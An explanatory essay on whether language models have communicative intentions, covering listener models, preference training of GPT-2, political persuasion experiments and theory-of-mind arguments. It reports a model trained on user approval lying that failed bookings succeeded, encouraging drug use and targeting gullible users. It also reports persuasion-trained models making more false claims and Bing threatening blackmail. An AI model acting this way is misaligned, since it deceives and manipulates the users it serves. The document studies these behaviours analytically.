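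Human raters preferred the chosen messages to those GPT-4 wrote without simulating an audience, and the simulated audiences agreed fairly well with the raters in five of eight scenarios. But the raters only judged how effective a message would be, and nobody sent the messages to real recipients. Such judgments can be far from the actual effect, as they were when experts expected STOP's tailored letters to work.

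### Practising on a listener

The systems described so far predict a listener's response each time they produce a message, but *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a listener only during training. The paper is about how people shorten their descriptions as they get used to each other. For example, you might tell a visitor to meet you on the eighth-floor patio of the computer science building, and the next time just say "the patio". Large models that handle both pictures and text usually keep giving full descriptions long after everyone knows what they are talking about.

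The speaker was the base version of Gemma 3, a Google model. It played games with a listener model in which the same four pictures kept coming up. In each turn the speaker produced four descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed a picture from each. The shortest description that led to a correct guess was the winner:

$$u^*=\arg\min_{u\,:\,\text{guess}(u)=\text{target}}|u|$$

where |u| is the number of words. Training then made the speaker more likely to produce the winner than any description that was longer or had misled the listener. The researchers never showed it examples of people shortening their descriptions.

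It learned to shorten its messages anyway, with human listeners. During a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric shapes, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, people responded to its descriptions of photographs 52% faster than at first. In one game it stopped mentioning kites because two of the pictures had kites in them.

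Both parts of the score were necessary. Messages grew 7% longer over the game when Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, and a simulated listener did hardly better than chance when they rewarded only brevity. The combined score resembles the speaker's value in the Rational Speech Act model, which rewards informing the listener and penalizes the effort of producing the utterance.

The finished speaker, however, has no separate listener model. It receives the pictures, the earlier descriptions and the listener's earlier guesses, and generates the next description in the ordinary way. It may have learned to predict listeners internally, but the results can be explained without that. They do show that the speaker's way of producing descriptions was selected for its effects on a listener, much as Millikan thinks the imperative persists because people often comply with it. GPT-2's way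 of producing text was not selected for such effects.

### Getting a response and being understood

A programmer could give GPT-2 an aim of this kind without changing its parameters. GPT-2 could write twenty versions of a note to Omar, a separate listener model could estimate how likely each is to make him believe that the milk is off, and the program could print the one with the highest estimate. The goal and the choice would come from the rest of the program. If Omar were a child or spoke little English, a good listener model would lead to a different note. The combined system would represent an effect on Omar as a goal, as Grice's first clause requires.

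Grice asked for more than choosing words for their effect, and what these systems would count as a success shows why. The speaker that wrote "must bookshelves in the salad?" scores a description only by whether the listener ends up with the right picture, so nonsense that happened to tip the listener's network towards the salad would do just as well as a description of it. Secretly salting someone's food to make them drink succeeds in the same way. The compliment about the jacket probably even works better if the girl doesn't notice that the boy is being tactful.

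Cohen and Perrault's plan for requests is closer to Grice's account than their plan for informing. When the speaker asks John to leave, he leaves because he has recognised that the speaker wants him to, so the plan depends on that recognition. When Nina informs Omar that the milk is off, he has to realise that she believes it, but he doesn't have to realise that she wants him to believe it too. He could learn what she thinks by watching her face as she sniffs the carton. Cohen and Perrault deliberately set aside the condition that the speaker intends the hearer to recognise what the speaker is doing, until they had a better account of how hearers recognise plans.

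In the Rational Speech Act model, the basic speaker can't aim to have her intention recognised, because she plans for a literal listener who never thinks about speakers. A second speaker could instead plan for the pragmatic listener, who finds the object by asking what she was trying to pick out, so her plan depends on his recognising her intention. Her word choices change only slightly. For the blue circle, "blue" now gets a weight of 0.4 and "circle" a weight of 1, so she says "circle" five times in seven, compared with two times in three for the basic speaker.

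It isn't clear that people usually reason this deeply. Goodman and Frank report that participants mostly did no better than chance on games that required deeper levels of reasoning, though about 15% seemed to manage it in one more complex experiment. Grice's layered thoughts raised the same worry, and it would be unfair to require a program to do what most people don't do in the laboratory.

Giulianelli's definition allows a program to have the goal that Grice described. A programmer could specify a w\* in which Omar believes that the milk is off and knows that the author of the note wanted him to believe it. Grice's third clause takes more care to specify, because it concerns why Omar holds his belief. He could know what the author wanted and still believe that the milk is off only because he had smelled it. The description of w\* would therefore have to include his reasons, and the listener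 model would have to predict them. The simulator in the photograph game predicts only which of six pictures the listener will choose.

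## What changes when a model is trained on readers' reactions?

The system that described photographs ran a simulated listener before sending each message. Developers can also collect people's reactions in advance and train the model on them, so that it needs no simulated listener when it writes. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in the year of its release. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training the 774-million-parameter version on four tasks. Two were to continue passages from books, one cheerfully and the other with vivid physical detail. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

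### From people's choices to a score

The training went as follows:

1. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of the same passage.
2. A paid worker picked the best one. For the first task, that meant the most "positive and happy".
3. A second network, called a reward model, learned to score continuations so that the ones workers picked tended to score highest.
4. GPT-2 wrote two million more continuations. The reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made GPT-2 more likely to produce text with high scores.

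In the third step, the reward model treats a worker's choice as a matter of probability. Write x for the passage, y₀ to y₃ for the continuations and r for the score. The probability that the worker picks continuation b is

$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

If one continuation scores 1 and the others score 0, the worker should pick the one that scores 1 about 48% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the workers' actual choices as probable as possible.

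About 5,000 of these choices were enough for each of the two styles, and the main summarising models used 60,000. So nobody read most of what GPT-2 wrote during the fourth step. It learned mainly from predictions of what a worker would have picked.

### Reward minus drift

A model trained only to maximise the score soon stops writing coherent English. In one experiment, a program that had learned to recognise favourable Amazon reviews scored the text in place of the workers. GPT-2, trained this way, continued a love story with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program rated such text highly, presumably because it had learned from real reviews, which contained nothing like it.

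Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Let ρ be the base model's probability for a continuation and π the probability that the model in training gives it. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the continuations that π produces, is

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The penalty grows when the model favours a text much more than the base model did, and β sets how much this costs. The best possible π has a simple form:

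$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\rho(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

To see why, solve the second equation for r and put the result into the first. This gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The average of the logarithm in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other choice of π does better than π\*.

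Suppose GPT-2 is continuing a story in which three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and only two continuations are possible. It gives "The constable went on reading" a probability of 0.9 and "The constable smiled at them" a probability of 0.1. The reward model scores the first 0 and the second 1, and β is 0.5. The first continuation has a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9, and the second has a weight of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their total of 1.64 gives new probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.

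The constable now smiles nearly half the time, up from a tenth, and the average R is 0.25. It would be 0.10 if the model were left unchanged, and −0.15 if the constable always smiled, because the penalty would then outweigh the reward. With β at 0.1 he would smile almost every time, and with β at 2 only about 15% of the time.

The formula multiplies the base model's probability by a factor that depends on the score, so a continuation with zero probability under the base model keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. This training changes how often GPT-2 writes things it could already have written. The formula also matches the rule a Rational Speech Act speaker uses to choose words, with 1/β in place of α and a penalty for text that is improbable under the base model. Unlike that speaker, the trained GPT-2 writes without a separate model of the listener.

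### What the workers rewarded

Workers preferred the cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and the descriptive ones 86% of the time. They also preferred the cheerful continuations to those from a model trained on the Amazon program's scores 77% of the time. The workers' choices evidently contained information about cheerfulness in fiction that product reviews did not.

Workers preferred GPT-2's summaries to summaries written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But GPT-2 had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Workers liked the first three sentences of the source even more than GPT-2's summaries.

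Ziegler and colleagues had told the workers to penalise errors and had said nothing about copying, but workers can quickly check that a sentence is accurate by checking whether it was copied. The training therefore rewarded copying, which kept the summaries truthful. Of 30 summaries of each kind, the researchers found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 6 and 6 for the original model.

Readers also often disagreed about which text they preferred, which a single score doesn't show. Two workers shown the same four continuations chose the same one as most cheerful only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

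A bug caused the worst failure by reversing the reward while still training the model to keep its text close to natural language. Workers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

### From GPT-2 to assistants

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022, after first training the model to imitate answers that people had written. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed instructions much better than GPT-3 did. ChatGPT used a similar method later that year, and other companies adopted the approach. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes feedback from paid annotators as the usual step after a model has learned to predict text, and reports growing interest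 in using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. Post-training is now more varied. Other models do some of the judging, and some methods learn from judgements without a separate reward model. For tasks such as programming, a computer can check whether the answer works, so the reward doesn't depend on a reader's reaction.

Developers can also train a model to produce one kind of reaction. In *Audience-Centric Natural Language Generation via Style Infusion*, Moorjani, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to be persuasive or memorable, using people's choices between pairs of arguments and pairs of film quotes. They guided the training with a separate network, which predicted which argument people had found more convincing with 89% accuracy. Given the opening "When solving problems, dig", the original GPT-2 wrote "a hole in the ground and dig a hole in the ground" over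 and over, while the version trained for memorability wrote "deeper than a grave". The second phrase is easier to remember, but Moorjani and colleagues evaluated their models by features such as sentence length and readability. They didn't test whether readers were persuaded or remembered anything.

### An advertisement that sells

Suppose a shoe company runs a split test on its website, showing half the visitors the line "Run further" and the other half "Your knees will thank you". The second line sells more shoes, so the company drops the first. The company selected the second line for its effect on buyers, but the line itself doesn't predict what buyers will do and isn't trying to sell them anything.

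An experiment on a language model could therefore support any of four claims:

1. Its text has an effect on readers.
2. Training selected the model for having that effect.
3. The model predicts the effect.
4. The model pursues the effect, which means that it uses such predictions to choose its words and would choose others if they worked better.

Prediction should be considered separately because a system could predict exactly what would persuade someone without using that prediction. Selection doesn't guarantee an effect either. Moorjani and colleagues' model, for example, might persuade nobody.

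### Changing opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

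Models with no special training were already effective. Opinions moved 8.3 points further than in the control group when the prompt was only "Be as persuasive as you can", and 10.6 points when the model was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) likewise found that written messages from openly available models changed attitudes, in experiments with 4,829 people. These results support the first claim but don't show the effect of selecting models for persuasiveness, because the researchers only asked the models to persuade.

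Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In one, they trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the largest predicted shift. The table also includes two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training, whose details are not public. All figures are in percentage points.

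| Change | Effect on opinions | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Open models imitate successful conversations | +0.3, which could be chance | +4.9 |
| Open models send the reply with the highest prediction | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaces the version from August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The researchers chose the conversations for the models to imitate because they had been persuasive, which is a clear case of selection for an effect, but imitation hardly made the models more persuasive. Choosing replies by their predicted effect raised a small, 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for models that already had a developer's post-training, possibly because their candidate replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

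This second method is almost the same as having GPT-2 write twenty notes to Omar and a listener model pick one. The chatbot only writes the candidate replies. The reward model predicts how each would change the reader, and the program uses that prediction to choose one. The system as a whole therefore meets all four conditions, at least from one reply to the next.

The loss of accuracy is the more troubling finding. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since one model that the researchers told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasive models made more claims of every kind, and the models that made the most claims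 also tended to be less accurate. Training rewarded the models for moving opinions, whether or not their claims were true.

Information about the person helped surprisingly little. Giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, or training it on such information, added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. On tailoring, both studies agree with the trial of letters to smokers. A persuader who understood each reader well should gain something from tailoring, so the persuasive effects probably don't depend on much insight into individuals.

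Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) also tested persuasion in elections. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, they assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates, and found larger effects than video advertisements usually have. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Although Bailey and Torres describe the chatbots as trained to favour a candidate, the researchers only instructed them to, so this is again evidence that chatbots can persuade people without being trained to. Nature Asia's press summary of the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), adds that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. In all three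 countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims, although they were instructed to stick to facts.

### Getting people to act

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to act, which is different from moving their opinions on a scale. In two experiments with 14,779 participants in total, chatbots tried to get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing counted only if people went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. People the chatbots tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the other, than people who had chatted about something neutral.

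The prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers could have missed a moderate correlation between the two effects, because one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had 8. But of the eight prompts, the one that concentrated on facts changed opinions most and increased signing least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

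So "persuasive" covers at least two effects, changing people's opinions and getting them to act, and a model selected for one may be mediocre at the other. If a developer wanted signatures but trained the model on changes of opinion, it would probably have long, factual conversations with people who are unlikely to sign.

### Judging what would persuade somebody else

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three language models answer such posts and compared the answers with human replies that had earned a delta. For 100 posts, three crowd workers each read a human reply and one by GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model, and said which was more likely to change the poster's view. The majority chose the model's reply 83% of the time.

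This is weaker evidence of persuasion than it sounds, because every human reply had changed the poster's mind and nobody knows whether any of GPT-3.5's would have. Dönmez and Falenska also found that successful human replies were especially likely to share knowledge or point out similarities with the poster, and all three models did these things less often. The models expressed trust almost every time, with phrases like the one in the paper's title, so the workers may have been responding to good manners.

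Preference training depends on the same kind of judgement, because someone other than the intended reader says which text is better. Dönmez and Falenska suspect that such training makes models so agreeable. That is plausible, but they can't separate its effect from what the models had already learned from text, because all three models had been post-trained and the study had no base model for comparison.

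### Training on a thumbs-up

Ordinary preference data already favours some flattery. Williams and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models tended to confirm users' beliefs, with some evidence that preference training contributed. They also cite a study in which this training led models to mislead annotators about facts and computer code. They wanted to know what would happen if users' own approval became the reward.

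They started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each conversation the simulated user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the model more likely to write what had earned approval. Then the whole cycle began again. Within a few rounds the model was doing things it had hardly ever done before:

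- It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft.
- It agreed with political opinions however extreme they were.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, which they had no immediate way of checking. Sometimes it tried to put them off the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

In another version, only 2% of the users who came for something like therapy rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

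Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop the manipulation. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't measure how often real people would reward a lie about their booking, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of their other settings was unrealistic. But the experiment does show that training can select for manipulation that nobody asked for, even if only a few users reward it.

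Selection could explain why the model targeted the 2%, even though it treated people differently according to how they were likely to react. The model had practised on both kinds of user and could have learned two habits, with a cue for switching between them. Advertisers similarly use one line for runners and another for people with bad knees, though the lines themselves can't predict anything. Williams and colleagues let trained models write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad. Some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it was a distorted justification of whatever training had rewarded, which they call motivated reasoning. A model whose reasoning concludes that the user needs encouragement isn't obviously pursuing a thumbs-up, though its written reasons may be a poor guide to what produces its behaviour.

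### Whose aim is it?

The best reason to say that such a model has acquired an aim is that, unlike the shoe advertisement, it composes sentences nobody has tested. Training selected a way of producing text that keeps adapting to new people after the rewards stop. The booking model could also get the same result in different ways, by lying or by changing the user's mind about the trip. People acquire aims in a similar way. A child who finds that saying "please" gets results may begin by repeating a sound that worked, but we still regard the later wish for a biscuit as the child's own, not that of the parents who rewarded the word.

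In the political experiments, by contrast, the aim seems to belong to the researchers, who chose which side the chatbot argued for and could have reversed it by changing a line of the prompt. *Persuasive Natural Language Generation* (Duerr and Gloor, 2021) reports that psychologists require a persuader to act intentionally. The researchers did act intentionally, and they used the chatbot much as a campaign uses a leaflet.

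That answer doesn't work for every case. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the explicit text that GPT-2 produced when the reward was reversed, and the workers whose judgements shaped the model had marked such text as the worst. No developer in Williams and colleagues' scenarios wants users to miss their flights. At most, the developer wants satisfied customers, and Austin would have called the lies a sequel.

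The training process has an aim only in the loose sense in which evolution aims at sharp eyesight. It selects for behaviour that earns more reward, but the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters has no representation of customers or flights.

It seems better to ask what the trained model would do if its usual method stopped working. "Agree with the user" and "get a thumbs-up" lead to the same behaviour as long as users reward agreement. They lead to different behaviour with a user who says that he gives a thumbs-up only to people who contradict him. A model with a habit of agreeing would keep agreeing, whereas a model that aimed for approval would start to argue. A model might also argue because it had learned a separate habit for such users. Another check, based on Ward and colleagues' test, is to tell the booking model that the user has already submitted a rating that can't be changed.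 If the model was lying to get a good rating, it now has no reason to lie. If it still lies, it wasn't aiming for the rating, even though training on ratings taught it to lie.

We can answer such a question in advance for Hackenburg and colleagues' system. If somebody replaced its reward model with one that predicted movement in the opposite direction, the system would immediately pick different replies, without any retraining. Its aim, if it can be called that, is in a part that an engineer can replace. If a model trained on thumbs-up ratings has an aim, it is somewhere among billions of parameters, and a set of habits would explain the model's behaviour during training equally well.

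## Do today's AI assistants have communicative intentions?

An assistant that lies to get a thumbs-up may have an aim concerning its user, but on Grice's account, it would also have to intend the user to recognise what it was trying to do in order to communicate. *Conversations with Chatbots* explains why philosophers find such systems hard to classify. The way engineers build them gives good reason to doubt that they have beliefs or intentions. Yet chatbots converse well, and theories of conversation use beliefs and intentions to explain why conversations succeed.

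### Praying for rain

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, takes no stand on whether language models can have intentions at all. The claim is that they can't have intentions about anybody's mind:

1. A system that learns only from statistical associations can't learn what causes what.
2. Language models learn only from such associations, so they don't understand causation.
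3. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states. It is a theory about causes, such as that bodily damage causes pain.
4. So language models have no theory of mind, and no concept of belief.
5. To assert that it is raining, a speaker must intend to cause a belief in someone through that person's recognition of the intention.
6. So language models can't assert anything, or perform any other speech act that requires intentions of this kind.

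The first step is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing something and making it happen. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain on a given day was 71% more likely if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month, probably because droughts made people pray and the conditions behind a drought also tended to bring rain later. Pearl writes P(rain | prayer) for the probability of rain when someone observes that the church has prayed, and P(rain | do(prayer)) for the probability when someone makes it pray.

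Suppose a quarter of months are droughts, and the church prays after every drought and at no other time. It rains on 40% of days after a drought and on 20% of other days. Then

$$P(\text{rain}\mid\text{prayer})=0.4,\qquad P(\text{rain}\mid do(\text{prayer}))=0.25\times0.4+0.75\times0.2=0.25$$

If prayer did cause the extra rain, the second figure would also be 0.4, and the church records would look the same. So a learner with only the records can't tell whether prayer caused the extra rain.

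Suppose the church uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests, and the chatbot writes "Please God, make it rain" whenever someone mentions a drought. Tiehen grants that these words have their conventional meaning and that the chatbot might behave exactly like a human employee. But he argues that it would not be praying, because it does not understand that anyone might recognise the words as a request and act on it.

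The weak point is the comparison between text and church records. Pearl's argument is about a learner that only observes events, whereas people write about experiments and often state outright what causes what. Tiehen mentions researchers who are more optimistic about causal reasoning in language models, but assumes Pearl's view to work out its consequences.

Reward training weakens the comparison further, because the model learns from the results of its own interventions, which are the replies it writes. GPT-2 as released had not done this, so the second step fits it much better than it fits a current assistant. An assistant might still fail to understand causes, but Pearl's argument no longer shows that it must.

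### Where will Alice look?

Language models also do well on theory-of-mind tests. In the classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who understand false beliefs say that Sally will look in the basket. In 2023 a team at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a version in which Alice saves a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 answered that Alice would look in the original folder.

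Tiehen reports that, in one study from the same period, GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on false-belief tests. In another, the best models did as well as or better than people on every kind of task except recognising a faux pas. On questions that involve six layers of mental states, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and people 82%. Tiehen admits that such results, taken at face value, would defeat the argument, since six-year-olds obviously make assertions.

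The models may have memorised the answers. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories, GPT-3.5 did much worse. Later researchers tried to deal with this problem, so Tiehen argues instead that models may get the right answers in a different way from people. People can't see another person's pain, so they have to infer it as a hidden cause of crying. But the word "pain" is as visible on the page as the word "crying", so a model can learn how such words go together and answer the questions without inferring any hidden causes.

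That explanation fits some questions better than others. The story about the photo never mentions what Alice believes, so to answer correctly, a system has to keep track of who moved the file and who knows about it. Statistics about text might be enough for this, but a system that used them to track what each character knows would already have much of what people mean by a theory of mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines this general strategy of explaining away a model's apparently mental behaviour by giving a different account of its causes, and concludes that the strategy is a powerful challenge but not a conclusive argument.

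Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tried to test for the causal model itself. They objected that the usual tests check only for success on social tasks, and designed their own to test whether a language model has a coherent picture of how mental states and behaviour connect. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. This is better evidence for Tiehen's view than a failure on reworded stories, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and developers have long since replaced it.

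Part of the disagreement is about what "theory of mind" means. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) points out that researchers often don't define it. If it only means answering as people do, GPT-4 was already close in 2023. Tiehen requires the answers to come from a causal theory, which a test score alone can't establish.

Tiehen therefore adds an argument from behaviour. Because theory of mind is so useful, a model that had it would constantly plead, bargain, threaten and lie to get what it wanted. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it never followed up on the threat and had no apparent goal in making it. Tiehen sees little other evidence of such behaviour.

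But a system may understand people and want nothing from them, in which case it would have no reason to threaten anyone. There is also evidence that Tiehen doesn't discuss. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval lied about failed bookings and singled out gullible users, and Tiehen says that regular lying in pursuit of a goal would be far more convincing than any test score. The model may merely have learned habits that earned approval, but anyone who explains every lie this way can't also treat the absence of lies as evidence.

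### A tortoise and a takeaway order

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann made a more basic objection in 2024. He argued that speaking is an action, that an action requires a goal of one's own, and that language models have no such goals. If a tortoise crawling across a beach happens to trace the ideal solution to a problem that is tormenting someone walking there, the tortoise has not told that person what to do. Gubelmann accepts that a chatbot is far more likely than a tortoise to give good advice, but holds that it isn't telling anyone anything either.

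The tortoise example makes the argument look weaker than it is, because the tortoise's trail is a coincidence, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on the question. Another of Gubelmann's examples avoids this problem. In it, a racist in San Francisco dictates an order, full of slurs and grammatical mistakes, for a Chinese restaurant. Her AI assistant corrects the grammar, replaces the slurs, translates the order into Chinese and makes the phone call. Although the assistant does nearly all the work of communicating the order, it doesn't want the food or wish to spare the staff's feelings.

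Gubelmann suggests testing for intention by asking whether we can sensibly distinguish a malfunction from a deliberately bad answer. A police officer can misread a number plate or knowingly write down the wrong number. But if ChatGPT gives useless advice about hunting deer, we wouldn't wonder whether it is trying to protect the deer.

Reward training has blurred this distinction. Williams and colleagues' model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because such replies had earned good ratings. Gubelmann would say that the model's goal still came from outside. Following Kant, Gubelmann contrasts a watch, which has only the purposes its maker gave it, with living things, since even a single-celled organism works to keep itself going without anyone telling it to. Gubelmann thinks that only beings that have purposes of their own in this way can have intentions.

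This explains where an organism's most basic goal comes from, but not why a speaker needs such a goal. A court interpreter says what other people want said. Whether she communicates with the judge seems to depend on whether she knows who is listening and what they need to understand, and it is hard to see what her drive to stay alive adds to that. Gubelmann allows that current models may be first steps towards artificial organisms, which could speak. Until such organisms exist, the argument supports those who hold that the creators of AI systems are liable for the harm they cause.

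Montemayor (2021), in *Language and Intelligence*, argues that a genuine intention to communicate requires joint attention. People in a conversation attend to things together, and this gives them common ground. If two flatmates are both looking at a dripping tap, one can say "Again!" and the other will understand. Montemayor was writing about GPT-3, and argued that its way of picking out patterns involves no joint attention and so no genuine intention to communicate. Montemayor also worried that people would mistake such systems for real speakers and end up in fake and unreliable exchanges.

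Nina's note to Omar about the milk communicates something even though they aren't in the same place at the same time, so joint attention can't require that. Montemayor could say that the note relies on their shared kitchen and routine. But then an assistant that edits a document with someone also has common ground of a sort. When the user writes "make this shorter", the assistant has to work out which paragraph they have both been dealing with. For this to count as joint attention, the assistant would presumably also have to keep track of the user's attention, not only the paragraph.

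### What a two-year-old wants

Nuhu Osman Attah argues that critics who deny that language models have communicative intentions rely on strong Gricean assumptions about how people use language, and that evidence from psychology has made those assumptions untenable. Without them, Attah thinks, a fair comparison between models and people gives no good reason to suppose that the models lack such intentions.

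The assumptions can be very strong. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes a view, defended by Stephen Neale and Stephen Schiffer, that even using a word to refer to a particular thing involves a Gricean intention. Combined with other common views, this implies that we can't say which words a speaker has produced unless the speaker had the right intentions.

Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives examples that suggest such demands are excessive. In a familiar one, a two-year-old makes herself understood by pointing at a cookie and saying "want". Adults say "How's it going?" without trying to make anyone believe anything. When an official pronounces a couple married, the pronouncement counts whatever the official intended, as does a bid by Strawson's bridge player. Piwek, in *Conversational large language models are speakers*, adds that the intentions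 people report are typically rationalisations after the fact, and asks how we can be sure that training isn't giving machines implicit intentions.

These points remove an argument against the models having communicative intentions, but they aren't evidence that the models have them. The two-year-old may not meet Grice's third clause, but she wants the cookie and speaks to get it, and we know of nothing comparable in GPT-2.

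Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to critics that such theories make speaking too intellectual only if intentions have to be explicit thoughts that a speaker could put into words. An implicit intention is just a connection between a thought and what the speaker says, like the one between Sita's thought about the animal and her word "bat".

This is a good defence of the view that toddlers have communicative intentions, but it also makes the standard easier for a machine to meet. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have the right intentions, yet researchers can look for connections of this kind inside a network. In *They Infer What You Meant*, changing an internal state that reflected what a sender wanted changed the model's reply. That state did not reflect what the model was trying to say. But if someone found a state that represented what a reader should come to believe, and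 showed that it controlled the wording, it would be hard to deny that the model had an implicit intention.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, finds it implausible that chatbots want to communicate, but also implausible that they don't, because treating them as having beliefs and desires predicts their behaviour well. People who answer a question want to give a cooperative response and believe that their words express one. Frankish deliberately adopts the theory most generous to the models and still concludes that they have only a limited range of mental states.

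An assistant might have only limited desires, like a chess program that can be said to want to win but has no wish to please or humiliate its opponent. The assistant might want to give a good answer to "Is this milk off?" without caring whether anyone drinks the milk.

The worry is that people easily attribute beliefs to almost anything, including thermostats. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a way to check whether attributing beliefs to language models is useful. Their September study gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and how social science experiments had turned out.

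Each model responded to 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the thing in question was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder then hid some of the answers and tried to predict them from the rest, using only one number per case, z, which stands for the model's degree of belief. If the 16 answers were largely unrelated, no single number could predict the hidden ones.

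Some decisions come with a threshold τ, the probability above which it makes sense to say yes. For these, one version of their equation is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})}=\alpha+\beta\left(\log\frac{z}{1-z}-\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

where α is a general leaning towards yes or no, and β measures how sharply the choice depends on the belief. Suppose a model's degree of belief that Eva is the werewolf is 0.25, with α = 0 and β = 3. A bet that wins four points if she is and loses one point if she isn't is worth taking above a probability of 20%. A bet that wins only two points is worth taking above 33%. The equation predicts that the model will accept the first bet about 70% of the time and the second about 23% of the time.

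For the most capable models, the predictions put hidden answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation without one way of posing the decision, or without one of the three areas, and then tested it on the part left out. Weaker models were less coherent. They often answered yes only at a higher probability when the same decision was posed as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

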